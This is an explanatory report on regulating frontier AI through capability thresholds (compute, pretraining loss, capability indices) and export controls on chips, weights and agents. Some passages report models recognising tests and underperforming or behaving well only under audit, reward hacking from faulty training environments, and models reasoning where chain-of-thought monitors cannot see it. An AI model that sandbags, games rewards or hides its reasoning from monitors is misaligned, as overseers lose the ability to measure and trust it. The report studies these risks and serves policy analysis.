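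OpenAI also judged itself whether the safeguards were good enough, and decided they were. Because Critical is its highest level, Astra's successors can become much better at hacking without crossing another threshold. OpenAI would have to require stronger safeguards under the same general standard, which is that they "sufficiently" minimise the risk.

Anthropic is a rough comparison because it has no cyber threshold, yet it filtered Fable 5 and limited Mythos 5 to selected users. In November 2026 it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said he could delay it further if he was not satisfied with progress by January. A company can evidently be this cautious without a written cyber threshold, but if Anthropic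 had released the model on time, outsiders would have had no such threshold to hold it to.

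## Thresholds on general capability itself

A scaling policy covers only the dangers its drafters thought to name, and a new model may have abilities that nobody tests for. If the same general capability serves every task, a rule could limit that capability directly, without a list of dangerous abilities. The rule might require extra precautions above a certain level or set a cap that developers promise not to cross. It would need a measurable proxy, because nobody can observe general capability itself. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on two alternatives, pretraining loss and an index of test scores, and disagreed about how far loss could serve as a limit.

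### Training compute as a first filter

A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so it knows before training starts whether the model will exceed the threshold.

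Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in detail for such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and so potentially more dangerous. A developer could also count the operations early and outsiders could check the count, whereas test scores exist only once there is a model to test. But Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help to determine which safeguards it needed. The EU's threshold works roughly like this, since a provider can argue that its model is less capable than would be expected from its compute. Such a filter is much less useful if the most capable models fall below the threshold.

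### Why a fixed number ages

As algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year, as in the example Anthropic uses to explain its threshold for AI research. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 training operations to define a frontier model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, some of them far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that these include models that advanced the frontier. According to McCandlish, the rules did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face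 because they relied on that number alone.

Outsiders had generally assumed that Anthropic used more. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had estimated that leading models were trained with roughly 10^27 operations. He may be right about other developers, but he had little evidence, because most companies keep their figures secret and outsiders can verify training compute only if developers let them.

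Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's objection that a threshold this low could impose costs on smaller developers and give well-funded companies an advantage. How much it would burden smaller developers depends on how a law defines "large". Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend on AI development would exempt small firms however much compute they used. If efficiency triples every year, dividing the threshold by ten makes up for only about two years of progress.

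Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. But he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A limit on a company's total computing power would therefore restrict its progress even if a limit on each training run did not.

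### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is closer to capability than compute is, because it depends on what the model learned and not on how much computation that took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. A researcher gives the model text that it did not see in training. For each token, the researcher looks up the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

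loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the correct token in three places. The negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss, which is their average, is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.2. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

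OpenAI measures loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | 48% |

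These small differences multiply over a long text. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the model gives a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million (e^15) times as high. OpenAI's models began to produce new mathematics at a loss of around 0.76.

### The limits OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's chief scientist first published these measurements on 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data. If so, surprising new abilities should appear mainly when prediction improves. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make the tests less informative.

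Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wants each limit to come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. An ordinary test stops being informative once models score close to 100%, whereas loss can keep falling. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, and so before the model has become a capable agent.

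The limits would need to be in place soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's data, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, a developer starting from 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, between February and March 2027. The forecast depends on less than a year of data from one company. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data.

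Comparing loss across companies is harder still, because loss is an average per token and each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.50. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple per-token limit would therefore stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wasn't difficult. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to agree on the text, and OpenAI's competitors would be unlikely to accept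 a sample of its private code.

Developers also can't tell from a loss value which abilities a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. This uncertainty supports Pachocki's case for caution, because a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability at the next value. It also makes any particular limit somewhat arbitrary, since a limit of 0.70 might come just before a dangerous ability appears or well after.

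On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they argue people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

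This concern doesn't depend on any particular function, so a list of forbidden tasks wouldn't address it. But the proposal specifies no level or date. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's statement, calls the proposal "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of the principle, but fair if the text is read as a rule. Loss also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, so limits relative to human ability would need an additional measurement.

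### Many test scores in one number

An index of test scores measures the finished model. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's general capability and on the test's difficulty and slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 120 and 150. A model with a capability of 140 should score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 should score 95% and 50%. The hard test separates the two models by 23 percentage points and the easy test by 7, so the hard test is more useful for comparing them.

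Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match the scores it has. Some models have scores on both old and new tests, which lets Epoch compare models released years apart even if they have few tests in common. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* requires at least four test results for each model. Epoch fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

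A regulator who wrote such a number into law would have to specify which version of the index it refers to. Anthropic calculates its own index with the same method, using internal as well as public tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch's index and 174.6 on Anthropic's, so a cap of 170 would allow the model under Epoch's version and forbid it under Anthropic's. Epoch also warns that scores may shift slightly when it adds new results, even for models whose own results have not changed, so a model near the limit could cross it without being modified.

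An average score can also hide the ability that matters most. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scores lower overall but higher in software engineering, at 167. A general cap of 165 would block Astra and allow Fable 5.1, although Fable is better at the work closest to automated AI research. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

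### Models with the same loss

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own losses and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the fullest press account of his post, gives the comparison for four OpenAI models. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the capability index. The last two columns apply a limit of each kind, using illustrative cut-offs.

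| Model | Loss | Index score | Loss may not fall below 0.89 | Score may not exceed 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Blocked |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Blocked | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Blocked |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly double the length of task a model could complete, as METR measures it. If the same holds on Anthropic's version, o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o could. The loss limit would have allowed o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which is weaker.

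Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own measure, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. A limit on dangerous capability needs an upper bound, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to provide only a lower one, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 has almost the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. If developers had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, it would not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress over those years. The limit would matter more today, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. But METR found that improvement in OpenAI's index scores had not accelerated nearly as much as improvement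 in its loss since early 2026, so there is still no stable way to convert between the two.

Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", so Kaplan's comparison counts only against a limit based on loss alone. It still shows that Pachocki's limits would have to depend heavily on the other measurements.

### How easily a developer could avoid the limit

Customers don't buy models for their pretraining loss, so a developer loses little by making that number look worse. According to Kaplan, a developer could do this by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or leaving the model poorly matched to the format of the test text. The finished product could be just as good after reinforcement learning. Even developers who didn't intend to cheat would have less reason to choose methods that lower the loss.

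An index score is harder to lower without consequences. Customers notice if a company makes its model worse at coding and mathematics, and an auditor can repeat the tests if the company sells a good model but reports low scores. Kaplan's argument is convincing for models on sale, but weaker for internal ones, which have no customers and which outsiders can't test without the company's permission. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a score of 186.3, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

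A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models appear less capable than they are. The usual incentive is the reverse, and Epoch AI worries that developers optimise their models for particular tests to inflate their scores. A model might also recognise a test and underperform, which the developer could miss.

Critics of Pachocki's proposal disagree about how serious a problem gaming is when loss is the metric. In the LessWrong discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible metrics would be easier to game, though he agrees that deliberately sabotaging the number would be trivial. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having embedded evaluators, outside auditors with access similar to an employee's, who could look for such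 tricks.

### Whether a limit on loss favours a riskier method

If developers could not improve pretraining, they would probably invest more in reinforcement learning. They could start with a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and give it much more reward-based training. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan thinks this route is more likely to produce misaligned models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including behaviour that a task's designer rewarded by mistake. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

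He also offers some evidence that stronger pretraining helps. Anthropic put four models through the same round of post-training and scored their misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The scores fell as the pretrained models became larger and stronger:

- Claude Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Claude Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Claude Fable 5.2: 2.67

Four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

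Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve, since developers can build them from the same stronger models. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. A limit on the finished model's score would at least cover both kinds of training, but the developer can measure that score only after the reinforcement learning whose risks are in question.

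Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning but also have developers track the finished model's index score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These additions would catch models like o1 and o3, which a threshold on loss alone would miss. But Anthropic had trouble defining the last measurement for its own policy, and it would be no easier to define in a shared standard.

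### What a general cap would cost

With a cap on general capability, the enforcer does not have to decide what a task is for. Nobody has to distinguish a security audit from an attack, or notice when individually harmless requests add up to a forbidden task. Like the threshold that Astra crossed, a cap can apply before release and covers actions that no user requested, but it also covers abilities that nobody has named.

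But a cap on general capability restricts harmless work as much as harmful work. Anderljung and Hazell's trade-off allows a rough comparison with filtering. In the earlier example, where one request in 10,000 was forbidden, the harm a good filter prevented equaled the good it blocked if an average misuse did 101 times as much harm as an average legitimate use did good. For a cap that reduces the effects of misuse and legitimate use by the same share, that ratio would have to be 9,999.

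The true ratio may be lower, because many legitimate tasks don't need a frontier model. A cap barely matters to someone correcting spelling, but it might prevent a new kind of cyberattack. If it removed 90% of the harm from misuse and only 10% of the legitimate value, it would break even at a ratio of about 1,100. But the legitimate work it does affect includes research on new drugs and finding software flaws before attackers do. OpenAI's own statement cites such discoveries and treatments as reasons to keep building smarter AI.

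This calculation is of little use for assessing the danger that most worries Altman and Brockman, a loss of human control. A better filter would not prevent that loss, because it would not result from an accumulation of forbidden requests. The case for a cap is strongest for this danger, while a filter or vetted access will usually require giving up less to prevent known kinds of misuse.

How much benefit people would forgo also depends on how long the cap lasts. They would keep the models they already had, so a temporary cap would only delay new benefits. Pachocki's milestones are meant for deciding when to lift each limit. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Without such evidence, developers would have to keep a supposedly temporary cap indefinitely or lift it on weaker grounds.

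Even a strict cap on each model would not hold total capability constant. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as giving it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply that knowledge. A company could give a capped model better tools and run thousands of copies. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms. Stein-Perlman argues that capability could then jump when the cap ended or when someone stole the methods. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also recommends tracking how much of the work on new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

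Anthropic has adopted a delay of this kind. On 30 November Amodei said that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The new model's general capability triggers the wait, but the wait restricts a specific function, AI research. Anthropic therefore still has to decide which programming counts as research, unless it keeps the model away from all internal work for the two weeks.

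## Export control lists for AI

A cap or waiting period that a developer adopts voluntarily doesn't bind its competitors. Export licence requirements are an older and stricter way for governments to limit a powerful technology. For decades, export control lists have described dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses, by both function and capability, often in the same entry. Since 2020, they have described AI in both ways too.

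### How a control list works

In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps the list of dual-use items. An exporter works through it in roughly four steps:

1. Look for an entry that describes the item.
2. Check whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country.
3. See whether a licence exception applies.
4. Consider who will receive the item and what they will do with it, even if no entry describes it.

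An entry on an export control list can describe an item by technical parameters, such as the accuracy of a machine tool, or by function, as with software that guides a missile. Many entries also use the phrase "specially designed", and whether an item meets that description depends on how and why someone developed it.

US law has defined "specially designed" in two steps since 2013. An item first qualifies if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function named in the control list entry. A list of exclusions then releases many parts and programs. One exclusion covers anything developed as a "general purpose" commodity or software, with no knowledge that it was for a particular product or type of product. This exclusion makes sense for a battery that fits both tractors and tanks, but it also describes a language model quite well. The EU AI Act's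 "intended purpose" raises a similar question, but the evidence for it is mainly what the provider tells customers rather than the history of the design.

The fourth step is separate from the list. An end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with an item. For instance, an American company needs a licence to export even an ordinary laptop if it knows that the buyer will use it to develop biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, so the company can't avoid the rule by not asking. An end-user control depends on who the recipient is. In guidance from May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that advanced chips need a licence if they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company's office is elsewhere.

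### Satellite images and spyware

In January 2020 BIS added an entry for software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to recognise images, "to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds". Point clouds are sets of measured positions that together describe a surface. The software also had to do all of the following:

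- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle, in the images
- adjust the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find more such objects by matching their rotational patterns

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for exports to or by US government agencies. BIS had put the software in a temporary category meant to give it time to seek agreement with other countries. It extended the control twice, and the control reached the normal three-year limit in January 2023. After that limit, software in this category comes off the list unless BIS moves it to a permanent entry or the head of the agency publishes a finding that national security or foreign policy requires a longer extension.

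The narrow wording protected ordinary mapping software, but it also made the entry easy to avoid, because a program with typed commands instead of a graphical interface fell outside it. General-purpose models have since created a larger gap, because many can find the vehicles in a satellite photograph without the user training anything.

An earlier entry had the opposite problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including the United States but not China, that agree on common export control lists and apply them through their own laws. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions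 from outside.

The drafters listed systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself off the list to try to protect security researchers. But a penetration tester's toolkit also generates and delivers attacks, and a researcher who explains to a foreign software company how an attack on its product works may be exporting controlled "technology". In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from running a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. The US published a proposed version of the rule that year, received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and went back to renegotiate with the other Wassenaar members.

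In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also exempted information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The US version took effect in 2022, with an exception that allows most exports without a license but keeps restrictions on many foreign government customers. So even after the members had spent four years revising how the entry described the software's function, the US still relied on the user's identity to separate attackers from defenders, much as AI companies now do with vetted access.

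### Chips and model weights

For chips, BIS chose a level of performance. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies speed by the length of the numbers that the chip handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992. The original entry, from October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second.

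BIS dropped the data-exchange condition in 2023, so the A800 needed a licence too. It also added a measure of performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A 300-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,400 is below the main threshold but is still covered, because its density is 8. Without the density measure, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that were each permitted into the equivalent of a restricted large one.

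The exemptions reintroduced function as a criterion. The entry does not cover a chip with a total processing performance below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the 2023 changes included an exemption for consumer applications and required exporters to notify BIS of some chips just under the threshold.

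In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this approach to models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control list entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The entry required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for recipients that BIS considered low-risk. It did not mention any function. BIS reasoned that advanced models could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military planning and mass surveillance, and that the same file contained all these abilities. It chose to control weights because model designs are often public or easy to reconstruct, while few can afford the training that produces good weights.

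BIS thought that American developers would need to store model weights abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that foreign companies would find uses for the models that American ones missed. But it saw some risk of theft even in a close ally with strong controls, so it intended to attach security conditions to the licences.

The rule exempted published weights. US export rules generally don't apply to information anyone can obtain freely, and BIS judged that the benefits of open models still outweighed their risks. The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could download something better. This is sensible as trade policy, but it means the most permissive developer helps set the limit for everyone else. The rule is also stricter with a developer who sends weights to one careful hospital than with one who publishes them for anyone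 to download.

Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that industry and allied governments had protested, and that BIS did not formally remove the entry for model weights from the US list until November 2026.

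### Renting the chips instead of buying them

Controls on shipping a chip don't stop anyone from using it over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has similarly taken the view that no export occurs when a foreign user works with a program on an American server and can't download it.

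The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, closes much of the gap for chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on a customer of this kind later, and data centres that already had such a customer on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence.

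The threshold is fairly low. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A customer just over the threshold would therefore be far from able to train a frontier model from scratch, but could run one for many users or do a good deal of research.

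BIS calls this an end-use control, but it depends mostly on the user and the amount of computing power. The customer's use of the chips matters mainly for one exemption, for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS says these "do not pose the same national security threat". Applying the exemption again requires recognising a function, which is difficult. A social media company could rent 2,000 chips to rank videos and train a language model on them at night, and the data centre might not notice without looking closely at its customer's work.

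The rule must also cover customers who divide their orders. Morrison Foerster explains that the total includes chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources and act as one. A company that rented 11,000,000 TPP from each of ten unlinked data centres would apparently stay below the threshold at each. It would struggle to train a single large model across them, but it could run a separate set of experiments at each one.

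### China's draft list

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies that may be exported only with permission. On 16 October 2026, the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with others in biomedicine and solar power (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register each transfer of a listed technology, stating who will receive it and for what purpose.

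The draft followed a dispute over Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its maker moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but the Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese news magazine, describes the draft's technical conditions and connects them to this case. The main entries on models and agents, and two related entries on security, are as follows.

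| Entry | Treatment | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on Chinese "core data" | Prohibited | Training data |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Function and capability |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited | Function |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted | Training data |
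| Large models with at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | Restricted | Capability, partly by proxy |
| Agents that plan, cooperate or use tools at stated levels | Restricted | Capability |
| Agents that make fast decisions in complex, changing settings | Restricted | Capability |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted | Function |

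The two entries on training data protect the data, which a foreign user might extract from the model. They are neither function-based nor capability-based, and would apply to weak and strong models alike.

The entry for agents that plan, cooperate or use tools is the most detailed attempt so far to write agent capability into law. It covers any agent that meets at least one of three conditions. The first is breaking a job into at least 20 linked steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on each step. The second is coordinating at least 60 agents working at once, if they also meet conditions on speed and consistency. The third is handling at least 200 outside tools, with a 90% success rate both in choosing the right tool and in combining three or more. The first condition is less demanding than it may look. If every step had to succeed and failures were independent, an agent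 with 90% success per step would complete a 20-step job only 12% of the time (0.9^20).

The control on fast decisions covers an agent only if it meets several conditions, including reacting within 200 milliseconds and beating 90% of people on standard game tests. 荣 points out that this could include the engines behind Chinese companies' game-playing AI, which already outplays top professionals in games such as *StarCraft II*. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but might need a licence to transfer the engines. Lawmakers presumably had command of drones or troops in mind, but a capability threshold like this can cover entertainment as well as war.

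The model conditions can give different results for the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the threshold, but ranks in the top ten. A ranking also depends on who compiles it, and a model can stop being covered just because competitors improve, as it can under the EU's comparison with "the most advanced models". That would be a poor rule for preventing misuse, but it suits a government that also wants to keep a technical lead. 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the ministry as promising to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

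The draft has broad exemptions. It does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are therefore exempt despite having more than 2 trillion parameters, while 荣 expects the closed ERNIE 5.0 to need permission. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson says that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but giving foreigners access through a programming interface, app or website would not. Small versions that run on a customer's own device would also be exempt. Companies that release AI technology as open source, or install it in a cloud they own abroad, would get a licence almost automatically.

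### One model, every entry

Suppose a developer has a closed general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on ordinary public data. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters and ranks sixth in the world. It runs the coding agent, which can plan 30 steps ahead, choose among 250 tools and find software flaws. The model can also describe satellite photographs. The developer wants to install a copy on a foreign customer's servers. The table applies each entry as written, regardless of its current status or the developer's country.

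| Entry | Does it cover the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| US geospatial software, 2020 | No | Nobody designed the model for this, and it lacks the listed features |
| Wassenaar intrusion software | Probably not | The model can write attacks, but nobody specially designed it to |
| US chips | No | The entry covers the chips that the model runs on |
| US model weights, 2025 | Yes | Closed weights and more than 10^26 operations |
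| US data-centre rule, 2026 | No | It covers chips, and depends on who uses them |
| China: core or important data | No | The developer used neither |
| China: compute, size or ranking | Yes | It meets two of the three conditions |
| China: agents that plan or use tools | Probably | The agent exceeds the numbers of steps and tools, if it is accurate enough |
| China: agents that make fast decisions | Probably not | A language model usually takes longer than 200 milliseconds to decide |
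| China: agents for defence or government | No | These are not its main use |
| China: malicious code and software flaws | Unclear | It can do both, but the entries may mean only technology developed for the purpose |

The function-based entries mostly don't cover the model, although it can do much of what they describe, while the capability-based ones cover it even if the customer only wants to use it to fix billing software. But small changes to the example would change which entries apply. If the developer had trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, the US weights entry would no longer apply, though China's still would because of the ranking. This is realistic because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If the developer had already published the weights, neither entry would apply.

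How the customer gets the model matters most. If the developer keeps the weights in its own country and sells access over the internet, neither China's draft nor the US weights entry treats that as exporting the model. The customer can still have the agent search for flaws or study satellite photographs. Both governments would control possession of the weights much more tightly than use of the model. They have a reason to, because a developer selling access can refuse requests or close an account, which it can't do once the customer has a copy. But this approach leaves nearly all limits on function to the developer's own classifiers and vetting.

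If a company fine-tuned the model to break into phones, or built a program around it to deliver the attacks, that version or program would probably be "specially designed" for intrusion software, and the entry would then cover it. The entry would still not cover the original model, which supplies most of the skill.

### Telling civilian from military models

Hickey (2024) explains in *The GPT Dilemma* why function-based entries are hard to apply to general-purpose models. He was writing about governments that try to judge each other's intentions, but a licensing officer has a similar task. He uses two concepts from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely both sectors have adopted it. Vaynman and Volpe found that technologies with low distinguishability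 and high integration are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey puts general-purpose models in that group.

Civilian products differ in how hard they are to convert to military use. Turning a tractor factory into a tank factory takes time, money and visible new equipment. A medical diagnosis model can help with battlefield triage, a customer service model can analyse intelligence, and a delivery planning model can organise military supplies. Hickey argues that conversion becomes easier the more general a model is and the more it knows about the relevant field. A state would therefore find it hard to show that its models were purely civilian.

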